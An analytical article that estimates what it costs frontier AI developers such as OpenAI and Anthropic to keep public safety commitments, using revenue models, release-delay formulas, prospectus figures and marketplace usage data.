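# Estimating the commercial cost of keeping specific AI safety commitments

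## What a safety commitment costs, and compared with what

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have made public promises about how they will build, test, restrict, release and report on these models. A safety commitment is a specific promise of this kind, and a breach is a documented failure to do what a commitment required while it was in force.

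The commercial cost of a safety commitment is the profit a developer loses by keeping it. Reporting on a model's safety tests takes some staff time. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months loses the sales it would have made in that time, and perhaps some customers permanently. Developers seldom publish figures for the cost of a commitment, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from company accounts, usage data, the price of computing hardware and the few occasions on which a company visibly gave something up. The estimates can differ by orders of magnitude, partly because the commitments differ and partly because people mean different things by "the cost".

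### The promises and what they take

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out an early joint list of eight voluntary commitments, dating from July 2023. The companies promised to red-team their models (have people inside and outside the firm try to make them misbehave), share information on risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, report publicly on each significant new model's abilities and limits, research societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than anything on the market at the time, and the companies intended all eight to last until regulation took over. None of them obliges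 a company to delay or cancel a model.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the May 2024 commitments in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

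Most of the expensive promises are now in the frameworks that followed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve of them for its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve commit their companies to safeguards on deployed models, and eleven to securing model weights. Nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for revision, so the promise in force may not be the one that the company first made. Anthropic, for example, has since rewritten the version that METR read. In California, the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

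In its blog post *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it planned to make commitments to develop models past a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The cost of a pledge like that is harder to estimate than the cost of a clause in a framework, because the pledge doesn't specify what would count as keeping it.

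For the purpose of pricing, the document matters less than the resource that the promise ties up.

| What the promise takes | Examples | How the loss arises |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Delaying a release; pausing training until safeguards suffice | Sales come later, and rivals may get there first |
| Compute | Running safety research, evaluations or monitoring on the developer's own chips | The same chips could have trained or served a product |
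| Customers | Refusing certain users or uses; restricting access to a capability | Buyers go without, or go elsewhere |
| Staff and money | Red-teaming, securing weights, paying bounties for flaws | Wages, contractors, equipment |
| Information | Publishing capabilities, limits and test results; sharing findings with governments | Rivals, critics and regulators learn something useful to them |

One promise can fall under several rows. A training pause, for example, takes time and also idles chips the developer has already paid for. The signatories at Seoul evidently expected some cost in the last row, although it looks small. Their transparency promise exempts disclosures that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society.

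### The definition

The commercial cost of a commitment is the developer's expected profit if it breaks the commitment, minus its expected profit if it keeps it:

C = E[profit if broken] − E[profit if kept]

"Expected" means an average over the ways things might turn out, each weighted by its probability. Both terms have to cover the same span of years, since a developer may gain from a breach in the first quarter and pay for it in the third year. The difference breaks down into five parts:

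C = F + D + W + L − B

- F, forgone revenue: the sales that the developer gives up while it keeps the promise, less what it would have spent on serving them.
- D, direct outlay: wages, contractors and equipment that the developer pays for only because of the promise.
- W, displaced work: the value of what its existing staff and chips would otherwise have done. This is an opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative use of a resource.
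- L, lost position: later profit that disappears because customers, investors or employees have moved to a rival.
- B, commercial benefit: customers who buy because of the promise, staff who join because of it, and the lawsuits, fines and bad press that a breach would have brought.

It is easy to count the same loss twice. If a company hires ten extra people to test a model, their wages belong in D. If it moves ten people from product work instead, the product work they leave undone belongs in W, and counting their wages as well would overstate the cost. Likewise, F covers sales missed during a delay, and L covers only those missed afterwards.

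C can be negative. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told TIME in 2024 that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money" (Perrigo, *Inside Anthropic*). If that is true of every commitment, B outweighs the other terms and a developer loses money by breaking its promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded less sure in February 2026, when he said that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things even harder (Fortune, 2026). Both men have a reason to put it the way they do, Clark to appeal to customers and Amodei to answer people who doubt the company's sincerity, and neither gave a number. The two remarks are also compatible, because B may exceed the cost of some commitments and fall far short of the cost of others.

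### Four choices that change the answer

Suppose a developer holds back a new model for 30 days because a test triggered one of its safety commitments. Its older models bring in $8 million a day. The new model would replace them and raise revenue to $10 million a day. The direct cost of serving customers is half of revenue. The engineers needed 20 of the 30 days anyway to fix faults. During the other ten days, a rival launches and takes customers who would have brought the developer $100 million in gross profit over the following years. Before the test, the developer had estimated a one in ten chance of such a delay. All the figures are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that the commitment brings no commercial benefit and requires no extra spending.

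| What the estimate counts | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue that the new model would have carried | 30 × $10m | $300m |
| Revenue above what the older models earn | 30 × $2m | $60m |
| Gross profit above what the older models earn | 30 × $1m | $30m |
| The same, only for days that engineering did not need | 10 × $1m | $10m |
| The same, plus the customers lost to the rival | $10m + $100m | $110m |
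| The previous figure, as expected before the test | 0.1 × $110m | $11m |

By the definition above, the commitment cost $110 million once the test had triggered it, and its expected cost before then was $11 million. The largest figure in the table, which is also the easiest to compute from outside, is nearly three times too high. Most of the correct figure comes from customers lost to the rival, which an outsider would find hardest to observe.

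Estimates go most wrong when analysts choose the wrong counterfactual, which is what the developer would have done and earned without the commitment. If engineering work would have caused the same delay anyway, the delay adds nothing to the commitment's cost, even if the company attributes it to safety. Outsiders find it hard to tell which kind of delay they are seeing, because a company that is late has good reason to say it was being careful. In some cases, though, the cause is clear. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying an investigation by TIME, reports that Anthropic held up Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days in February 2025 because a controlled trial had indicated that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. After hours with the results, the company's testers were still not sure that the model was safe. An estimate can count all ten days, unless other work on the release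 was also running late.

The estimate also depends on whether losses are measured in revenue or in gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers. For a frontier developer, that cost is mainly inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer requests. A company that sells nothing for a month also avoids a month of inference costs, at least if it can use the chips for something else or does not have to rent them. Estimates based on revenue therefore overstate the cost of a delay, and they overstate it more if they ignore what older models continue to earn in the meantime. A delay postpones only the release premium, which is the extra gross profit the new model earns over what the old ones would have earned.

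Timing matters because many of the costly promises are conditional. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents these as a way to prepare for risks from AI without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The developer must have specified safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, and can wait otherwise. By design, such a promise costs little when it is signed. Its expected cost is the full cost of complying multiplied by the chance that the condition is ever met. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer faces the full cost, just when it has a finished product and impatient customers. The expected cost at signing is the right figure for judging whether a company was wise to sign, while the full cost is the one to use for judging how strongly it was tempted to break its word. A developer whose threshold no model has reached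 has kept its promise at a realised cost of about zero, so its clean record is little evidence that it would keep the promise when doing so was expensive.

Finally, the developer's private cost differs from the cost to society. In the invented example, the developer loses the $100 million that went to the rival, but society loses nothing by the move if the rival earns the same margin on those customers. The developer's accounts also omit what users lost by waiting ten days, which is whatever the model was worth to them beyond its price, and any harm to third parties that the delay may have prevented. A regulator deciding whether to impose a rule needs to know the costs and benefits to society, while someone asking how hard it was for a company to keep its promise needs to know the private cost. A developer's stakes in a commitment are what it stands to lose commercially, regardless of what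 a breach might do to other people.

### Why outsiders want the price

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, told Perrigo that company processes of this kind "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". An outsider who shares this worry would like to know in advance which developers will keep their commitments. Their promises alone don't show this because, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) states, everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without the cost of following through.

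Economists have a standard answer to this sort of problem, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) traces to a 1973 paper by Spence. An employer cannot see which applicants are able, but can offer higher wages to those with a certain level of education. If education is sufficiently harder for the less able, only the able will find it worth acquiring. If it is equally easy or equally hard for everyone, the employer cannot use it to tell the applicants apart.

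An AI developer that cares only about profit will keep a commitment when C is zero or less and break it when C is positive. A developer that also cares about preventing harm will accept a positive C, up to some limit. Both will keep a commitment that is free or profitable to keep, so an observer cannot tell them apart from that alone. The more money a developer loses by keeping a commitment, the fewer explanations there are for its behavior other than the one it gives. Published adherence scores that count every kept commitment equally are suspect for the same reason.

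Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought the idea of costly signals into AI policy in October 2023 with the paper *Decoding Intentions*. The paper defines them as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. It uses a fourfold scheme from international relations, the same scheme that the political-science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* is named after.

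Tying hands means making a commitment before an audience that will punish the sender for breaking it, such as a public promise to test one's models. The sender bears sunk costs at the start, for example by building a testing facility. Installment costs come later and recur, as with continuous verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in a data centre. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time. CSET's example is investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

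These types enter the formula in different places. Tying hands lowers C, even though it is called "costly." It makes a breach more expensive, so keeping the promise avoids a bigger penalty, which raises B. The promise becomes more credible because keeping it is now cheaper than breaking it. Sunk costs drop out of C once the developer has paid them, because the money is gone whether or not it keeps the promise. C consists mostly of installments, such as another week without the product or another month of chips spent on safety work. With reducible costs, the developer bears a large D now and hopes for a B later.

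CSET warns that signals can be noisy and that commercial actors may think about the costs differently from governments. This warning applies to any outside estimate.

### Claude in 2022

The paper's best-known commercial example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. The paper classes the forgone revenue as an installment cost. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur (quoted in The Decoder, *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). One of the paper's co-authors, Helen Toner, sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Axios (2023) relayed media reports that the paper was one source of tension between the board and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the weeks before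 the board dismissed him for a few days.

Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Amodei's stated reason was that a release might start an arms race. But Perrigo says training ended that summer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Perrigo wrote that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but showed no calculation. Amodei, in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI. Amodei is better informed, but he also benefits from describing the decision as expensive, because a larger sacrifice is a stronger signal of commitment to safety.

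The loss in question is nearly all L, lost position. Claude had no sales to postpone in 2022, and a few months of early subscriptions would not come to billions. The estimate reaches billions only if an earlier Claude would have become what ChatGPT became, and if Anthropic, then a start-up of roughly 50 people, could have found the money and computing power to serve that many users. Perhaps it could have, since investors rushed to fund OpenAI's success.

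The length of the delay is also unclear. Amodei's reason for waiting lapsed when ChatGPT appeared, and by his own account Anthropic then felt free to release, but Claude came out more than three months later. Some or all of that time may have gone on ordinary preparation that Anthropic would have needed anyway, which would not count as a cost under the definition. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision to wait as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, and its executives counted that reputation among the assets that would keep the company independent. Any value the reputation had in hiring or fundraising reduces the net cost of the delay.

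Anthropic also had no promise to break at the time. Its blog pledge about capability thresholds dates from March 2023, and METR dates the first published framework of this kind to September of that year. The episode can help estimate the cost of a delay of several months at the start of a new market, but it doesn't directly measure how much a developer will pay to keep a promise.

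## Company accounts: what a late release costs

Anthropic had nothing on sale when it held Claude back in 2022, so its accounts from that year can't show what the delay cost. A developer that delays a model today already has paying customers, so its accounts, where outsiders can see them, help to estimate forgone revenue (F). They are much less useful for estimating lost position (L).

No frontier developer publishes profits model by model. The nearest substitute is an outside estimate of what OpenAI earned in the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model.

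### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) made the estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They published it in January and revised it in March, after new information led them to raise their estimate of inference costs and lower their estimate of marketing costs. They couldn't separate GPT-5's revenue from the rest because the available figures cover OpenAI as a whole. Their estimate therefore covers a bundle of everything the company sold in the 127 days from 7 August, when it released GPT-5, to 11 December, when it released GPT-5.2. The bundle includes ChatGPT, the paid interface for software developers and older models such as GPT-4o.

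The revenue estimate is based on two monthly figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew exponentially in between, it averaged close to $1.5 billion a month over the period, or about $6 billion in total.

They worked out the inference cost from annual totals. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13.1 billion, and it reportedly kept 33% of that after paying for inference, so it spent roughly $8.8 billion on running its models. Epoch gave GPT-5's period the same share of the year's inference as of the year's revenue, which comes to $4.1 billion, and added $0.2 billion for servers and networking. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or around 30% of revenue. (The unrounded figures come nearer to $1.8 billion.)

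Epoch wanted to know whether the model paid for itself, which requires counting every cost. The cost of a delay depends only on the items that the delay would change.

| Item | Epoch's estimate | Would a later release have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1bn | Yes, the part that depended on the new model |
| Inference and other computing | $4.3bn | Yes, if OpenAI could use the chips for something else or stop renting them |
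| Staff who run and sell the models | $1.2bn | Hardly |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | Hardly |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2bn | No |
| R&D in the four months before launch | $5.3bn | No, OpenAI had already spent it |

The R&D figure attracted attention because it is more than twice the gross profit. Epoch started the count in April 2025, after OpenAI released its earlier model o3, and assigned those months about 35% of an estimated $15 billion of R&D for the year. The researchers admit that the starting date is arbitrary. Some of the work on GPT-5 began earlier, and some of what OpenAI learned will help later models. But the R&D is a sunk cost once the model is finished, so the $5 billion is not part of the cost of a delay.

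Epoch tested the margins by repeatedly drawing each cost at random from a plausible range. In 90% of the draws, the gross margin fell between 25% and 45%. The operating margin, which also subtracts staff, marketing and administration costs, centred on −5% and ran from −30% to 10%. The inputs come mostly from press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff. Epoch discloses commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

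A gross profit of $2 billion over 127 days is about $16 million a day. If all of it depended on GPT-5, a 30-day delay would have cost OpenAI about $470 million. If a tenth did, the delay would have cost $47 million. Epoch's range for the gross margin puts the larger figure between about $360 million and $650 million, so uncertainty about the margin affects the estimate far less than uncertainty about GPT-5's share of the profit.

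The larger figure is implausible anyway. OpenAI already had revenue of more than $1 billion a month before GPT-5 came out, compared with an average of about $1.5 billion afterwards. If sales of the older models would have held steady without GPT-5, about a third of the profit depended on the new model, and a 30-day delay would have cost around $160 million.

OpenAI wouldn't have borne all of that. It reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Epoch left this payment out because it divides the profit between the two companies without changing the total. On revenue of $6 billion, the payment would be $1.2 billion, leaving OpenAI with about $0.8 billion of the gross profit, or $6 million a day. Neither company has confirmed the rate, and Microsoft passes some revenue back, but a commercial partner may still absorb a large part of what a safety commitment appears to cost.

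There is also an error in the other direction. According to press reports that Epoch cites, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on inference for paying users, and most of the rest of its inference spending went to free ChatGPT users. During a delay, the free users would have kept using older models, and OpenAI would still have paid to serve them. If a delay loses only paying customers, the right margin is the margin on those customers, about 66% by these figures. A new model also attracts free users, so the true margin on the lost business is probably between 30% and 66%.

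### Whether the premium waits

Multiplying a daily figure by 30 assumes that the release premium is the same every day and that the developer never recovers it. A better estimate has to account for the premium shrinking as the model ages, and requires working out why it shrinks.

If the daily premium is M at launch and decays exponentially at rate λ, it is M × e^(−λt) after t days. It halves every 0.69/λ days and totals M/λ over the model's whole life.

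Suppose first that rivals cause the decay. Their models improve by the calendar, so the new model is worth M × e^(−λt) a day on day t whether or not the developer has released it. A developer that waits d days loses the premium for those days and collects the rest as before. Adding up the lost days gives

Loss = (M/λ)(1 − e^(−λd))

If the premium has a half-life of three months, a one-month delay loses about 21% of the total, because it removes the earliest days, when the premium is highest.

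Now suppose that the decay starts only at release, because what ends the premium is the developer's own next model, and that model slips by d days as well. The developer then collects the same series of payments later. It loses only the discounting, the amount by which money now is worth more than the same money in d days. With a discount rate of ρ,

Loss = M/(λ+ρ) × (1 − e^(−ρd))

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a one-month delay reduces the present value of the premium by 0.8%, and at 25% a year by about 2%. Even these figures may overstate the loss in a fast-growing market, because the postponed premium arrives when there are more customers to pay it.

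If the premium halves every three months, a 30-day delay in the first case costs the equivalent of 27 days of the premium at its initial level. In the second case, with a 10% discount rate, the same delay costs about one day's worth.

The first case fits GPT-5 better. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the model's short time at the top to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Google would have had no reason to wait if OpenAI had been late. The first case can also apply to a developer with no close rivals. Wang and Soni of Reuters, who reviewed Anthropic's prospectus before it was published, report that Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. If the next model is already in preparation and arrives on schedule, a model released 30 days late has 30 fewer days at the top.

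The second case requires the whole sequence of releases to be delayed. That could happen if the safeguards for one model occupy the people who would have been finishing the next, or if all the leading developers waited together, since each one's rivals would then be delayed too. The same commitment could therefore cost a developer more than twenty times as much to keep alone as to keep alongside its rivals.

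Drug makers face a stricter calendar, because a patent expires on a fixed date however late the drug launches. The industry long quoted a standard cost for each day of delay, which researchers at Tufts University re-estimated and found to be much lower. A drug's sales usually build up over years, so a day's delay loses a day of mature sales just before the patent expires, discounted over the years in between. A delayed frontier model loses its best days of sales immediately. In either industry, anyone who prices delays by the day can make the mistake of applying a best-seller's figure to every product.

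### How fast the premium fades

In Epoch AI's record of changes in the capability lead, the median time in the lead is about seven weeks. If the premium halved in that time, a 30-day delay would eliminate about 35% of its total value, compared with 20% for a half-life of three months. The loss in dollars would be slightly lower, equal to 24 days of the premium at its initial level instead of 27, because a premium that shrinks faster is worth less in total.

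Seven weeks is probably too short for this purpose. A model that loses first place by a small margin doesn't lose half its market advantage on the same day, and some customers care more about price.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing are a second source of evidence. US companies that want to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because they can be liable for false statements in it, the S-1 is better evidence than a leak. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The company amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results and on 10 November to add a price range. The commission declared it effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced the shares (Anthropic, 2026).

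More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, similarly concludes from the filing that new models seem key to igniting growth. If Anthropic released models at a regular pace and revenue from each declined exponentially, the 80% would imply that each model's revenue has a half-life of about 2.6 months or less, close to the three months in the worked example. But this half-life measures how fast customers leave one Anthropic model for anything newer, including the next Anthropic model, so it is weak evidence of how fast rivals catch up.

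A third estimate comes from models that anyone can download and run. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch's finding that these trail the best closed models by about four months. After that, customers can get similar performance without paying the original developer, although many will stay for convenience. If the premium has a four-month half-life, a 30-day delay would cost about 16% of it.

Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the best-known argument based on these short lifetimes when he objected to US government limits on who could use frontier models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Ball wrote that developers recoup a significant part of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before competition squeezes their margins, and that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window".

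Based on the half-lives above, a week's delay costs 4% to 9% of the premium, which supports Ball's point about the window. His link to training costs is weaker. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI fell about $3 billion short of recouping GPT-5's R&D even without a delay. A 30-day delay that cost $160 million would have widened that gap by about 5%. OpenAI also kept earning after the window closed. Including GPT-5.2 and the following months, Epoch estimated gross profit at about $4 billion and R&D at more than $7 billion, and thought the models might break even given another three months.

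Delays may do more harm through their effect on investors. Epoch notes that even an unprofitable model demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and helps a company raise money for the next one. A company that depends on new investment could therefore lose more from a month without a release than its gross profit shows.

### How large the premium is

One way to estimate M is to look for a jump in revenue after a release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays figures that people with knowledge of the matter gave the Financial Times in August. OpenAI's run rate (its latest revenue scaled to a full year) had risen 35% so far that quarter and passed $40 billion. The newspaper attributed the rise to the July launch of GPT-5.6, after a sluggish start to the year.

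A run rate of $40 billion after a 35% rise implies just under $30 billion at the end of June, so the increase was a little over $10 billion a year. Epoch estimated OpenAI's revenue at $2.1 billion for February, or about $25 billion a year, so it grew roughly 4% a month from then to the end of June. If that pace had continued, OpenAI would have added about $2 billion a year by late August without GPT-5.6. At Epoch's 30% gross margin, the remaining $8 billion a year is a premium of about $7 million a day in gross profit, a fifth of OpenAI's total at the time.

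This estimate is rough, partly because the 30% margin dates from 2025. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also cut prices fivefold in July, so some of the new revenue may have come from cheaper use of the models, at a lower margin. But OpenAI might have lost customers to rivals over the summer if it had released nothing, in which case the true premium was larger than the jump.

Anthropic's accounts have the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and Soni report that the company told investors new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Customers mostly pay for what they use, so a better model can raise sales within days. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company expects this payment pattern to continue. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic released many models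 in that time, often within weeks of each other, and the totals don't show which sales depended on any particular one.

The 80% figure doesn't show this either. If every customer switched to a new model on its release day and spent the same amount as before, all of the revenue would come from the new model, but the release premium would be zero.

The best model doesn't always earn the most. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, tracks what 70,000 businesses spend on AI. In its breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, which Willison reproduces, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% and the more expensive Fable 5 for 8.0%. Safety commitments restrict the most capable models most, so the release they delay may be one that few customers would have paid for at first.

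The third quarter of 2026 is the closest Anthropic's accounts come to a test of what falling behind costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the first amendment to the company's S-1, that revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% to $11.6 billion the quarter before. The blogger thezvi, who read the whole S-1, links the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again after Opus 5.5. If he is right, the revenue shortfall relative to a normal quarter measures the cost of lagging for a few months.

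The shortfall is hard to estimate because it depends on what revenue would have been in a normal quarter. If revenue had grown by another 144%, it would have reached about $28 billion, making the shortfall $11 billion. If it had grown by the same dollar amount as in the second quarter, it would have reached $18.5 billion, making the shortfall $1.5 billion.

It is also unclear whether weaker models caused the slowdown. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, and thezvi mentions claims that business is seasonally slow in the third quarter. New releases also contributed to the slowdown, since Anthropic disclosed that price cuts introduced with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Any estimate of the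 extra revenue from a release has to subtract such cuts. Revenue still grew by more than $5 billion, so a few months of less impressive models may have slowed Anthropic's growth but didn't shrink its existing business.

### A month's delay at 2026 revenue

The figure of $16 million a day for GPT-5 is out of date. At an annual revenue run rate of $40 billion and a gross margin of 30%, OpenAI's gross profit in August 2026 was about $33 million a day. The table applies the two formulas to a 30-day delay, with a discount rate of 10% a year and a three-month half-life in the last column.

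| Share of gross profit that depends on the new model | Rivals cause the decay, three-month half-life | Rivals cause the decay, seven-week half-life | The successor slips too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $88m | $80m | $3m |
| A fifth | $180m | $160m | $7m |
| All of it | $880m | $800m | $34m |

The middle row has the most evidence because it matches the jump after GPT-5.6. The choice of half-life hardly affects the estimate, but whether rivals keep advancing during the delay changes it by a factor of more than twenty, and that can't be determined from a company's accounts.

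Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day. Its gross margin is less certain. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. The margin would be 45% if all of that went on serving customers, but Anthropic also needs computing power to develop its models. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's S-1 Draws Reactions*, reads the filing as showing a gross margin of 85.4%, with some caveats that he considers minor. If a fifth of Anthropic's gross profit depends on its newest model, as a fifth of OpenAI's seems to have done, and rivals do not delay their own releases, a 30-day delay would cost between about $450 million and $850 million.

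Both margins are averages across all customers, but a delay affects the extra users a new model would bring. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. If the extra users run on that more expensive capacity, the company earns less from them than from its average customer, so a delay costs it less than the average margin implies.

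A month's delay saves nothing, however, on capacity under take-or-pay contracts, which the buyer pays for whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has signed cloud agreements worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Unless Anthropic can use the idle chips for research, the delay costs it nearly all of the forgone revenue.

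None of these sums includes L. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, but press accounts of the filing give no estimate of what that would cost. Financial Express reports that five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If an average-sized customer among those five left for a rival during a delay, Anthropic would lose about $9 million of revenue a day for as long as that customer stayed away.

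## Usage and spending data: what being first is worth

A developer's accounts show how much customers spent, but not which customers chose a rival because a model was late. The best evidence of that comes from marketplaces and payment companies that track which models people use and buy. This evidence mainly helps estimate L (lost position), the part of the cost that company accounts barely cover.

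### Why pioneers win, and how often they fail

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) names three sources of advantage for a company that enters a market first. It can build a lead in technology, through patents or through experience that lowers its costs. It can secure scarce assets, such as production capacity, before anyone else wants them. Its customers may stay because switching takes money and effort, or because they know its product works and are unsure about competing ones. But later entrants have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, wait to see what customers want, and move faster when the technology changes.

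Early studies found that pioneers held large market shares. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that the method used in these studies overstated those shares. The studies surveyed only surviving firms, so they missed pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and a successful latecomer could describe itself as a pioneer. Golder and Tellis instead used reports written at the time on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that nearly half of the pioneers had failed and that the average market share of pioneers was around 10%. The companies that led their markets during the early growth phase did far better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

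AI coding tools have followed a similar pattern, but faster. Microsoft's GitHub opened the market in 2021 with an assistant built on an OpenAI model. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, and a year later the investment-data firm PitchBook credited it with 54% of enterprise coding (*Anthropic*, 2026).

Some of the classic first-mover advantages look weak when a large AI developer faces only a short delay. Early revenue can pay for scarce computing power, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets at the time of its amended prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. A 30-day delay costing $450 million to $850 million, the range estimated from its accounts, would use up less than 1% of that and hardly change how many chips the company could rent. A start-up of 50 people, as Anthropic was in 2022,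 has no such reserves.

Usage data could also help a leader train better models. But business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, are unlikely to let the company train on their prompts, since many objected when it wanted to keep them for 30 days just to check for misuse.

Followers also learn directly from the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Anthropic told investors that distillation accounted for 5–7% of its revenue, according to a Financial Times report cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. Some of the company's revenue therefore came from helping other developers catch up. It cut the activity back in the third quarter of 2026.

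Any remaining advantage of being first comes from habits, contracts and tools built around one model. If these ties are strong, a developer that loses customers during a delay will struggle to win them back.

### What happens when a new model arrives

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. It publishes how many tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use) each model processes per day. Fradkin (2025) used these counts in *Demand for LLMs* to follow three releases between January and April 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each model jumped at release and settled within a few weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed this pattern even though it was the first Gemini model to top many of the standard tests. These results suggest that a model released after its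 competitors can still gain users quickly.

The three releases differed in whose customers they attracted. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, use of Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. Use of the two Gemini models grew with no visible drop in use of other models. Fradkin warns that these comparisons can mislead if something else changed in the same weeks, or if the release itself drew people to OpenRouter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also free at first, with limits on how much each developer could use it.

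Claude 3.7 Sonnet happens to be the model that Anthropic held back for ten days over the biological-weapons trial. Fradkin's result suggests that many of the people kept waiting were already paying Anthropic for the previous version. If a share s of a new model's revenue replaces revenue from the developer's older models, then

Release premium, in revenue = (1 − s) × revenue of the new model

In the invented example of a delay at the start, the new model earned $10 million a day and the old ones had earned $8 million, so s was 80%. Fradkin doesn't give a value of s for Claude, and Anthropic's share of OpenRouter grew in early 2025. But s could plausibly be high, and if it is, the ten-day delay cost much less than ten days of the new model's sales.

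*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to December 2025 and adds company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also has a post at Amazon. Turnover was rapid. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month, compared with 30% in September, and none of the ten existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point during the year.

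A company can lose market share without losing customers if the market is growing. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, it gained substantial share from Google and Anthropic, but Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate drop in the use of other models. Daily use of OpenRouter had grown from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion in the first months of 2025, and Google and Anthropic missed some of the growth while keeping most of their existing use.

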